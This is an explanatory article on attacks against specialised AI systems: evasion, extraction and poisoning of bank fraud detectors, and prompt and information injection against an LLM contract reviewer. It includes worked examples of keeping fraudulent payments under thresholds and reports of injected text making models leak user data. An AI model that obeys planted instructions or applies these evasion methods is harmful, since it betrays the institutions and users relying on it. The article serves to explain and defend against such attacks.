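# Attacks on specialised AI systems, and through them on the institutions that use them

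## What is a specialised AI system, and what does an attack on one look like?

A specialised AI system is a machine-learning system that an institution uses for one narrow task, such as scoring card payments for fraud or checking contracts for unusual clauses. A fraud-scoring system, for example, learns from past payments how to separate fraudulent ones from honest ones, rather than following a rule that someone wrote out. Learning from examples opens the system to a kind of attack that ordinary software does not face. An outsider can change what the system does without breaking into the institution's computers, by supplying some of the data it learns from or some of the data it receives once it is in use.

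Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The communities that work on it use different terms, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common taxonomy.

### A bank's fraud detector

*Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative design for a fraud detector at a European retail bank, not one bank's live system. When a customer pays by card, the software turns the payment into 87 numbers, called features. Some give the payment's amount, currency and type of merchant. Others give the distance from the cardholder's home region or show whether the device is familiar. The rest measure the number and total value of the card's payments over the past hour, day and week, compared with the cardholder's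 own habits. A trained model combines the features into a single number, the score, which estimates the probability of fraud. The whole process has to finish within 200 milliseconds.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* writes the score as ŷ = h(x, θ), where x is the list of features and θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. To train the model, its builders collect past payments and label each one 1 for fraud or 0 for genuine. An algorithm then searches for the θ that brings the predictions closest to the labels. The builders test the model on payments they kept out of training.

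The bank turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. It either blocks a payment that scores above the threshold or sends it to a human analyst, depending on the amount and how far the score exceeds the threshold. Many systems add hand-written rules on top. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing such rules, describes ones that accept, flag or decline a payment based on its score and features, and that staff can switch on or off at any time. A thief can therefore get a somewhat suspicious payment through, as long as it scores below the threshold and trips no other rule.

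Banks differ in when they run the model. In the setup described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, the bank applies simple blocking rules before it authorises a payment. The learned model scores the payment shortly afterwards, in time to block the card but too late to stop that first purchase. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), real-time checks tend to avoid disrupting genuine customers, and much of the fraud remains to be caught later.

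Investigators then phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments, and the answers become new labels for training. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied this loop on 12 million transactions with the payments company Worldline, whose setup allowed 100 alerts a day. To detect fraudulent cards, they combined a model that learned from recently investigated alerts with one that learned from older payments whose outcome was by then reasonably certain. The models must be retrained because customers change their habits and criminals change their methods, a problem known as concept drift. But the newest labels come mostly from payments that already scored high, so a new fraud that scores low may take a long time to reach the training data. *FAA Framework* (2025), a study of automated fraud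 investigation, describes random sampling of payments as crucial for this reason.

A detector's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. In the profile by Mestre and colleagues, a bank processes 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08%, or about 3,360, are fraudulent. Recall is 0.83, so the detector catches roughly 2,790 frauds and misses 570. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 0.71, which means about 1,140 false alarms a day. Since nearly 4.2 million payments are honest, the false positive rate is about 0.03%. It has to be that low because at 1% the bank would flag about 42,000 honest payments a day to catch fewer than 3,000 frauds. Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment raises both recall and the false positive rate, so with fraud this rare the bank can lower it only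 a little.

The detector's ordinary miss rate also matters when judging claims about attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the change they want. This detector already misses 17% of frauds, so a thief whose technique gets 17% of fraudulent payments through has gained nothing from it.

### A language model set up for one task

The fraud detector belongs to what Vassilev and colleagues call predictive AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Its best-known form is the large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A law firm that wants help with contracts will rarely train its own model. Instead, it configures a general model from a developer. The firm writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the model's other input. These might direct the model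 to compare each clause with the firm's standard terms and list the departures. The firm may also connect the model to a document store from which software fetches relevant passages (retrieval-augmented generation), or train it further on the firm's own examples (fine-tuning).

To the lawyer, the contract reviewer looks as narrow as a fraud detector, because it takes in a contract and returns comments. But it is narrow mostly because of its instructions, and the underlying model can still follow others. A thief can choose the amount of a payment, but can't use that number to give a fraud detector instructions. The contract reviewer receives the firm's instructions and the other side's contract as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words the model should obey. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel.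 They compare it to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database treats text that a stranger typed into a form as a command.

In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the shared channel by placing instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. An attacker can also plant false evidence, such as an invented market report, where an AI system will read it and act on it. This is called information injection, and it requires no instructions.

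The two families overlap in practice. A language model can do a classifier's work, such as judging whether a review is favourable. *FAA Framework* explores using a language model to investigate payments that a detector has already flagged, so one bank could run both kinds of system.

### Four points of attack

An attacker can reach either kind of system through its input, its training data, the answers it gives, or the software and permissions around it.

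| Point of attack | Fraud detector | Contract reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A thief chooses the amount, merchant and timing of a payment | The other party writes the contract that the model reads |
| Training data | The thief's past payments become examples in the next round of training | Text that an outsider put online enters the data from which the model learned |
| Answers to queries | Each approval or refusal gives a hint about where the threshold lies | Repeated questions draw out the confidential system prompt |
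| Software and permissions | A supplier ships a tampered code library | The model can open files or send email, and a stranger's text sets it to work |

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so that it later makes errors that suit the attacker. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker usually needs access to both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and the model's later inputs, to present the trigger.

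The answers matter because an attacker who collects enough of them can build a working imitation of the model, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as often a step towards other attacks. The fourth point covers a good deal of ordinary computer security, such as third-party code, as well as risks specific to AI, such as a ready-made model that its supplier poisoned before a bank or law firm installed it.

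### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Without one, a claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues starts with three goals an attacker may have. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as an approval for a stolen card. An availability breakdown denies legitimate users a working service, either by overloading the model or by corrupting it until its answers are useless. A privacy compromise extracts confidential information, such as training records or the model's parameters. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, where a user gets round the owner's limits on what the model will produce.

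Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, with white-box and black-box attacks at the extremes. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. Few real criminals know this much, but testers assume it to find the worst case. White-box testing can include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence in place. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. In a transfer attack, someone without inside access builds the attack against a substitute model and then uses it on the real one.

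An attacker in a "black-box" attack may know more about the system than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that anyone who knows a system's task also knows roughly what data it uses. A card thief, for example, can guess that a fraud detector considers a payment's amount and country. But attackers also face constraints. Biggio and Roli give the example of malicious software, which must still do its damage after the attacker has disguised it. Similarly, a fraudulent payment must still bring the thief goods or money.

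### Misleading a system and attacking through it

An attacker may mislead a system into making a wrong decision, or use it to reach other systems, data or people. For the institution, this distinction matters at least as much as NIST's list of goals.

The main risk to a fraud detector is that an attacker misleads it into passing a payment it should have stopped, and the bank loses the money. The model only returns a number, so an attacker who controls that number can influence the bank's decision but gains no foothold beyond it. Some attacks do more than mislead the model, though their reach is still limited. In a membership-inference attack, for instance, someone uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

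Both harms can occur when an AI system reviews contracts. The other party might word a damaging clause so that the model lists it as standard, and the client signs. Or, if the system is allowed to search the firm's files and send messages, an instruction hidden in the contract might make it send out copies of another client's documents. Vassilev and colleagues report research demonstrations of this second harm. In some, planted text made a model send a user's uploaded data to an address the attacker controlled. In another, injected instructions made the model coax the user into revealing their name and then pass it on.

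An institution is more exposed when the language model runs as an agent. Software repeatedly prompts the model for a next step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and feeds the result back in. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code inside the institution. The damage depends on what the system can access, and hardly at all on how well it does its job, so a system that reviews contracts is more dangerous if it can open every file in the firm than if it can open only one contract.

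NIST classifies both a falsified summary and a hijacked agent as integrity violations, so its categories do not reflect this distinction. Some attacks also fit both sides of the distinction. For example, a face-recognition check that accepts the wrong person makes a wrong decision and also lets that person in.

### The spam filters

Criminals and advertisers were attacking email filters in all these ways before most researchers took an interest. Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in security and therefore, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack.

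Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, written at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories in the early 2000s, described the contest between spammers and filters as it happened. Early spam used stock subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and mail programs blocked them. When filters began to search the body of the message for telltale words, spammers broke those words up with stray punctuation or invisible formatting code, so that people could still read them but a word list would not match them. Some filters then stripped out these additions and counted them as further evidence of spam. Others used Bayesian methods, learning from past mail how strongly each word points to spam and combining the evidence. Spammers got around those by padding their messages with common English words, which would now be called evasion of a learned model.

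Like the bank, the defenders were handicapped by the need to avoid false alarms. Losing a genuine message is usually far worse than letting an advertisement through, and Fawcett cites one research team that called a message spam only when its estimated probability of being spam passed 0.999. A threshold that high protects genuine mail, but it also lets spammers through whenever they keep a message's estimate at or below 0.999.

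Researchers caught up in 2004. According to Biggio and Roli's history, two groups showed that year that a few well-chosen changes could leave a message readable but defeat linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. From 2005, spammers put their text inside images. Filter developers added software that reads text from images, so spammers covered the images in random noise, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

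Researchers also showed that an attacker could corrupt the training data of SpamBayes, a widely studied spam filter, by sending it messages stuffed with dictionary words. After learning from these messages, the filter raised the spam score of every word in the dictionary, so its owner's ordinary mail began to score as spam.

Researchers held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. The term "adversarial example" came later, from work on image-recognition networks that drew wide attention in 2014. Many papers have dated the field from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

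## How can a changed input change the decision?

An attacker who wants to evade a trained model has to solve an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, x* the altered one, f(x) the model's decision and c(x, x*) what the change costs the attacker. The attacker then tries to

minimise c(x, x*), subject to f(x*) ≠ f(x) and x* ∈ F(x),

where F(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker could really produce starting from x. Much of the research on evasion concerns what belongs in c and F, and how an attacker can solve the problem while knowing little about f.

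### A fraud score with three inputs

Suppose a bank scores payments with an invented formula:

z = 0.004 × amount in euros + 1.5 if the merchant is new to the cardholder + 1.0 if it is night − 3

The bank converts z into a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and blocks the payment if p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above zero. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression.

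A thief who tries to spend €900 at night with a new merchant gets z = 3.6 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 3 = 3.1. This makes p about 0.96, and the bank blocks the payment. A daytime payment of €300 to the same merchant gives z = 1.2 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.3 and p ≈ 0.43, so it goes through. Setting z to zero gives the largest amount that passes in each situation:

| | New merchant | Familiar merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Night | €125 | €500 |
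| Day | €375 | €750 |

Waiting until morning triples the thief's limit at a new merchant and has almost no downside, unless the cardholder notices first that the card is missing. Using a shop that the cardholder already visits would double the daytime limit, but the thief may not know which shops those are, and they may sell nothing worth stealing. The easiest way to get the full €900 is probably to make three daytime payments of €300.

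An attacker does better to stay well below the threshold. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) instead assumes an attacker who can change the input only by a fixed amount and drives the score as low as possible within that limit. It argues that a defender can stop an input that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly. Under the invented formula, a daytime payment of €370 to a new merchant scores 0.495 and would fail if the bank lowered its threshold to 0.45, while the €300 payment would still pass.

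### Following the gradient

With three inputs, the thief can find a good change by inspection. A realistic fraud detector may use 87, and an image classifier takes in several numbers for every pixel. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute its gradient instead, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this, the fast gradient sign method:

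x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the true label y. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce J while the examples stay fixed, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to increase J. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every entry of x moves up or down by the same amount, ε.

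For a fraudulent payment under the invented formula, J = −ln p. The gradient of J is −(1 − p) times the weights 0.004, 1.5 and 1.0. All three components are negative, so the method subtracts ε from each input.

The method works well on images. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a large network's answer for a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They attribute this to tiny changes adding up. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, three inputs shift the score by 0.002, while 100,000 inputs shift it by 70. Even logistic regression is vulnerable when it has enough inputs. The error rate of one such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99% after a step of ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is black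 and 1 is white.

That arithmetic is exact for logistic regression. For deep networks it assumes that the output changes almost linearly near the input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this. The networks' output was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works on deep networks, but the reason is still in dispute.

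Later methods take many small steps and move the input back inside the permitted range after each one. Following the gradient can still fail for reasons that have little to do with the system's security. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks that detected malicious PDF files, the search often stopped almost immediately because the score was nearly flat around the starting point. They added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones, and many of the attacks then succeeded. The first result alone would have made the networks look much safer than they were.

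### Learning from the model's answers

An outsider rarely has access to the model's gradient, and some models have no gradient to compute. Fraud detectors, for example, often combine many decision trees, which sort payments by a series of yes-or-no tests, so the score changes in jumps rather than smoothly. The outsider can still submit inputs and observe the results. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's numerical output, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final decision.

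If the bank returned p for every attempt, an attacker could work out the whole invented formula from four payments. Because ln(p/(1 − p)) = z, each score gives one equation in the formula's four unknown numbers. Daytime payments of €100 and €200 to a familiar merchant return p ≈ 0.069 and p ≈ 0.100, or z = −2.6 and z = −2.2. The extra €100 raises z by 0.4, so the weight on the amount is 0.004 per euro and the constant is −3. One payment to a new merchant and one at night give the other two weights. This is a simple case of model extraction, which means copying a model by using its answers. Such simple algebra doesn't work on larger models, but an attacker can estimate their gradient by changing the inputs slightly and watching the score.

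If the thief learns only whether a payment went through, he can still find the limit by repeated halving. Ten attempts locate a limit between €0 and €1,000 to within a euro. For inputs with many features, the Boundary Attack starts with an input the model accepts and moves it step by step towards what the attacker wants, keeping only the steps that the model still accepts. HopSkipJump improves on this by using the model's answers near the boundary to estimate the best direction to move.

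Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service that answers anyone, but it is harder against a bank, where each query is an attempted payment and a few refusals may get the card blocked. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents a decision-based attack for tabular data that therefore allows for a cost on each change and for features the attacker cannot change.

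An attacker can avoid most of these queries by building a copy of the system and searching for a successful input on the copy. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF detectors, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's structure. They trained a substitute on 100 files, labelled with the real detector's answers, and built their attacks against the substitute. These attacks fooled the real detector nearly as often as attacks that used full knowledge of it. Against a simple linear detector, an attacker with full knowledge almost always succeeded by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of knowing which features the detector counted and what type of algorithm it used.

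An attack built against one model can also work on another because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar decision boundaries, though it may succeed much less often. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples built against it directly, and 40.9% of those built against a second network trained to resist such attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the success of a transferred attack depends mainly on the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model used to build it. They also report that researchers trained a model to imitate Proofpoint's commercial email protection and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

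### Why a payment is harder to alter than a picture

The fast gradient sign method needs a step of about ε = 1.24 to bring z below zero for the €900 payment. This changes the amount to €898.76 and the "new" merchant and "night" values to −0.24 each. The formula scores the result as genuine, but no such payment can exist, because a merchant is either new or familiar.

The size of the step means little here, either, because it depends on the units. If the bank recorded amounts in hundreds of euros, the same ε would take €124 off the payment instead of €1.24. Researchers measure changes with a norm, a mathematical rule for the length of a list of numbers. One norm counts how many inputs changed, another takes the largest single change, and the most familiar takes the straight-line distance. These are a fair guide to what a person would notice in an image, where every input is a brightness on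 the same scale, but each column in a table has its own meaning. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one input changes, but the result is a different case that may deserve a different decision. Similarly, adding the word "not" to a contract is a very small edit that can reverse the meaning of a clause.

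The review sorts the limits on an attacker into three types: some features, such as a date of birth, cannot change; values must stay valid; and some features must agree with each other. If a form lists a mortgage, a credit-card debt and their total, an attacker who changes one must change another to keep the total correct.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, would drop the requirement that an altered input resemble the original. They argue that it hardly matters whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A thief cares about the attack's utility, u = g(x*) − c(x, x*), where g is the gain if the altered payment succeeds and c is the cost of altering it. A change from $200 to $2,000 is obvious, but it is the better attack if it evades the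 detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues include preserved meaning among their criteria for a realistic attack. For theft, Kireev and colleagues seem to be right, because the bank loses the money however little the payment resembles the original. For a loan, it matters whether an applicant who reports a new job has actually found one, because the change is an attack only if it is a lie.

Such constraints did not protect the model in one test. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tried three image attacks on a model trained on about 560 loan applications, treating the rejected ones as fraud. Unmodified versions from a standard software library failed every time, because the software stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, but this model rejected anything above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, though in one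 of them 87% of the values were unrealistic. The success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers forced every value to be legal and froze fields such as age and credit history.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that classifies network traffic. The original HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, but it did so by writing numbers as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. After the researchers discounted unrealistic rows, the rate was 0.12%. A version that corrected the illegal values changed 42.9%, and an attack designed for tables changed 89.2%. A bank that tested only with image attacks might therefore be too alarmed by the raw figure, or might discard the impossible rows and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

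Both experiments were better at keeping the data in a valid format than at keeping its features consistent with one another. Silva and colleagues used only four features and left the links between features to future work. Some newer attacks account for these links. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes one, CaFA, that infers rules from the data, alters a row, and then uses a logic solver to correct any violations of those rules.

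An attacker who finds a row of numbers that satisfies every rule must still produce a real payment, program or document that yields those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the constraints on doing this. The attacker can make only certain changes. The altered object must still do its job and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any cleaning that the defender applies before the object reaches the model. Images are the easy case because the attacker can set each pixel independently. Software is much harder because adding one feature of a harmless app to a malicious one requires bringing in the code that supports it, which changes other features too.

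Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. The thief who splits €900 into three payments causes one too. Each amount is smaller, but a real detector also counts the card's payments over the past hour, and that count goes up. Side effects may raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't tell which in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can succeed only if the attack on the numbers succeeds, but success on the numbers is not enough. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that even when published attacks alter real network packets, researchers rarely check whether the packets still do harm. Altering a real object without breaking it is not always difficult, though. Biggio and colleagues could easily add keywords to a PDF file but could not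 safely remove them, so they only added them. Pierazzi and colleagues took the same approach with Android apps, inserting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Their software needed only a few minutes for each malicious app.

### Instructions and material in one stream

A law firm's AI contract reviewer is vulnerable even if it has no threshold for the other side to cross, because it receives instructions and material through the same channel. Software joins the system prompt, the lawyer's question and the contract into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then looks up each token in a single table, which gives a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the firm's instructions or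 a stranger's document, so the embedding doesn't record who wrote it.

The model then passes these numbers through many layers. In each one, an operation called attention updates the numbers at a given position with a weighted sum over the positions up to that point. Separated by source, the sum is

h = Σ (firm's text) αⱼvⱼ + Σ (contract) αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the contribution from position j and αⱼ is its weight. If the contract's words have any weight, they enter the calculation that produces the model's next word or its next call to a tool. And they need some weight, since a reviewer that gave the contract none would be useless.

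Developers label the sources a model reads by putting markers around the document, giving each passage a role such as "user" or "tool", and adding warnings not to follow instructions found in the material. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers these useful practices but not a hard security boundary. The labels are more text in the same stream, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested that tendency by measuring which role a passage appeared to have inside the model. The passage's style affected this more than its label did. The model treated a command on a web page as a user's request if it sounded like one, even when the label marked it as tool output. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was more complete.

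Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, the comparable flaw in databases, by sending the command first, with gaps in it, and supplying the untrusted text separately to fill them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not work for language models because English lacks the formal grammar that lets a program tell which parts of an SQL query are commands. For example, "send a copy to the following address" may be an order to the model or a clause in a contract it is reading.

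Pant and colleagues go further and argue that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. Suppose an ideal observer looks at the model's internal numbers for a passage and guesses whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same range of numbers equally often and 1 when they never overlap. At TV = 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time. For single embeddings the overlap is certain, because both sources use the same words. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, the paper assumes an overlap and does not prove one. The theorem also rules out only perfection, and gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. It does not apply to designs that process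 trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave permission to use a tool to a program outside the model.

### Where the comparison with a classifier fails

Prompt injection roughly fits the optimisation problem for evasion. The attacker controls part of the input and wants a particular output from a model whose parameters stay fixed. Pant and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found near-meaningless strings that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply instead of refusing. This closely resembles evasion, and the attack also transfers, since the same strings worked on several models.

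But an attacker usually doesn't need to search like this. The thief has to discover which amounts get past the fraud detector, while the other side in a contract negotiation can write in plain English what it wants the model to do. It doesn't have to keep its changes small, although it may want to hide the words from human readers. It can also cause a much wider range of results than the thief can, because a fraud detector returns only a single number.

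The nature of the error differs too. A payment is fraudulent or genuine whatever the model's score, so an evasion produces a wrong answer about the input. With an injected instruction, the same sentence can be legitimate in the system prompt and an attack in the contract. The mistake concerns who had the authority to give the instruction, and a correct reading of the words will not settle that. (Keeping instructions apart from material would not help against information injection, which needs no instruction.)

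This makes success harder to measure. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) separates the presence of an injected instruction from its effect, since a model may receive one and carry on with its task. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that a model can execute the planted text, process it as part of the document, or ignore it. A test that counts only executed instructions would score the last two the same, but the difference matters to a lawyer. If the other side has put an instruction to an AI system into a contract, a model reviewing the contract should report it along with the other unusual clauses. A model that silently skips the passage omits something the lawyer needed to know.

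## How can bad data corrupt a model before it is used?

An attacker poisons a model by supplying some of its training examples. The institution does the training itself, so the attacker has to choose examples by predicting how they will affect the model.

Researchers write this as a problem with two levels. Let D be the institution's own data, A the examples the attacker adds, J the training loss and G the attacker's gain from the finished model. The attacker tries to

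maximise G(θ*) by choosing A, where θ* is the θ that minimises J(D ∪ A, θ).

The part after the comma is ordinary training on the combined data. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, describes the standard version, in which G is the model's loss on the clean data and the attacker wants the model to err as much as possible. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve every case. Attackers who know the model and its data can still find a good answer by starting with arbitrary examples and repeatedly moving each one in the direction that raises G fastest. A thief, for whom G is the money gained, usually knows neither the model nor D.

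### A threshold that moves

Suppose a bank's fraud detector sets its threshold midway between the average legitimate payment in its training data, €100, and the average fraud, €500. It blocks anything above €300. The training data contains 1,000 legitimate payments, and an attacker gets another 100 payments of €700 added, labelled "legitimate". The average payment labelled legitimate rises to about €155 and the threshold to about €327, so a fraud of €320 now passes.

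With n legitimate payments on file and k poisoned ones of amount a, the threshold moves by

½ × k(a − 100) / (n + k).

The attacker can push the threshold further with more payments or larger ones, but legitimate payments dilute the effect. If the bank had a million legitimate payments on file, the same 100 would move the threshold by three cents. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that real banks process so many payments that even a large number of fraudsters working in parallel could hardly add enough to affect training, and that evasion is the greater danger.

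### What the attacker can corrupt

For the attack to work, the €700 payments must be labelled "legitimate", although the old threshold would have stopped them. A bribed analyst could enter false labels, but the attacker may not need them. Accomplices could spend €700 each with their own cards and confirm the payments when the bank phones. The labels would then be correct, because nobody has stolen anything, even though the accomplices made the payments only to raise the average. Checking the labels will not reveal this kind of attack. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that leave the labels alone "clean-label poisoning".

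A backdoor is more selective. Accomplices might make many genuine payments of one odd amount to one merchant, until a flexible model learns that this combination is safe. Thieves could then pay that merchant the same amount with stolen cards, while the model treats all other payments as before. The invented detector is too simple for this because training adjusts only one threshold.

An attacker can also poison a model at its supplier, before the institution acquires it. The institution then gets a faulty model even if its own data is clean.

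Unlike bad training data, false entries in a collection that a language model searches leave the model unchanged. If someone slips a false memo on "standard terms" into a law firm's document store, the firm's AI contract reviewer may retrieve it and rely on it the same day. This is called information injection, or prompt injection if the memo contains an instruction. The firm can undo it by deleting the memo, whereas a model trained on a bad example keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

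### A detector that learns from its own mistakes

A thief can poison a bank's fraud detector without accomplices if the bank trains it on the detector's own decisions. When the detector passes a fraudulent payment and nobody disputes it, the payment enters the next training set as legitimate and counts as evidence that similar payments are safe.

The thief might begin attacking the invented detector with 100 payments of €299. Retraining then sets the threshold at €309. Another 100 payments of €309 raise it to €317, and 100 of €316 raise it to €324, which lets the €320 fraud pass. This takes 300 payments instead of 100, but the thief steals money with every one of them.

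The calculation assumes that no new honest payments pull the threshold back and that no cardholder complains. Complaints do the most to break the loop. A bank can wait for complaints before it trains on a payment, but its detector then adapts more slowly to new kinds of fraud. The two-model system that Carcillo and colleagues studied is one compromise.

### The Milan experiments

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) at the Politecnico di Milano tested the loop on real transfers from an Italian bank. They built six detectors and trained them on about 476,000 transfers made between October 2014 and February 2015. Five were a logistic regression, a support vector machine (here also a linear model), a neural network and two methods based on decision trees, one of them a random forest. The sixth combined the random forest with a detector of unusual payments.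 Because the bank's records held few frauds, the researchers added artificial ones, bringing fraud to about 1% of transfers.

The simulated attacker has malware on 30 customers' devices, can read their past transfers and can make new ones in their names. The attacker studies how much each victim usually sends and when, then drafts a transfer to match. A substitute model, which the researchers call the Oracle, scores the draft. If the Oracle rejects it, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again. Drafts that pass go to the bank. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes that victim's account. Otherwise, the bank adds the transfer to its training data as legitimate. The bank retrains the detector every week or fortnight, and the attacker raises the amounts and the number of transfers over two months.

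With fortnightly retraining, the results were:

| What the attacker knew | Stolen from 30 victims | Share of victims the bank protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | €42,000 to €350,000 | 54% to 91% |
| Its features and retraining schedule | €51,000 to €388,000 | 53% to 90% |
| Everything | €213,000 to €1.03 million | 0% |

The ranges cover the different detectors and three strategies, from cautious to greedy. The zero in the last row follows from the set-up, because an attacker with a perfect copy of the detector submits only transfers that the copy accepts. Losses depended heavily on the type of detector. An attacker without full knowledge never took more than about €105,000 from the random forest, but took well over €300,000 from each of the two linear models in some runs. Knowing the features did not consistently help the attacker.

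It is unclear how much of this money came from poisoning, because none of the experiments compared the attack with one on a detector that never learned from the thief's transfers. The reported poisoning rates imply that the attacker who knew nothing about the detector got only about 55 to 113 fraudulent transfers into the training data, at most 0.024% of the total. That may have been enough, since a flexible model can adjust its boundary in one small region and these detectors gave recent transfers extra weight. But the customers' own histories also helped the attacks. The detectors used features such as the time since the customer last paid the same account, so once a first fraud passed, the thief's account was no longer new to that customer, and the next transfer would look safer even without retraining. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave broadly similar results, except that an attacker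 with full knowledge took nearly twice as much from the neural network when it was retrained weekly.

The attacker in these experiments also has some unusual advantages. Customers never notice the missing money, so the bank protects a victim only if its detector flags a transfer. A total loss of €350,000 averages about €11,700 per victim in two months, which many people would notice. The attacker who "knows nothing" also has a large set of older transfers from the same bank, which Paladini and colleagues concede is hard to obtain. However, the attacker faces unusually strict detectors, which wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of honest transfers, compared with about 0.03% in the bank profile by Mestre and colleagues. A real bank could not tolerate so many false alarms, and a less sensitive detector would let more fraud through.

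Ventura extended the attack to eight detectors and combined several models in the Oracle. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the attacker took between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims when the money went to Italian accounts. Transfers abroad, which the detectors treat as more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000, so a thief who can't open an Italian account would take over 90% less. The €2.5 million figure averages more than €165,000 per victim, so the assumption that nobody complains matters even more here.

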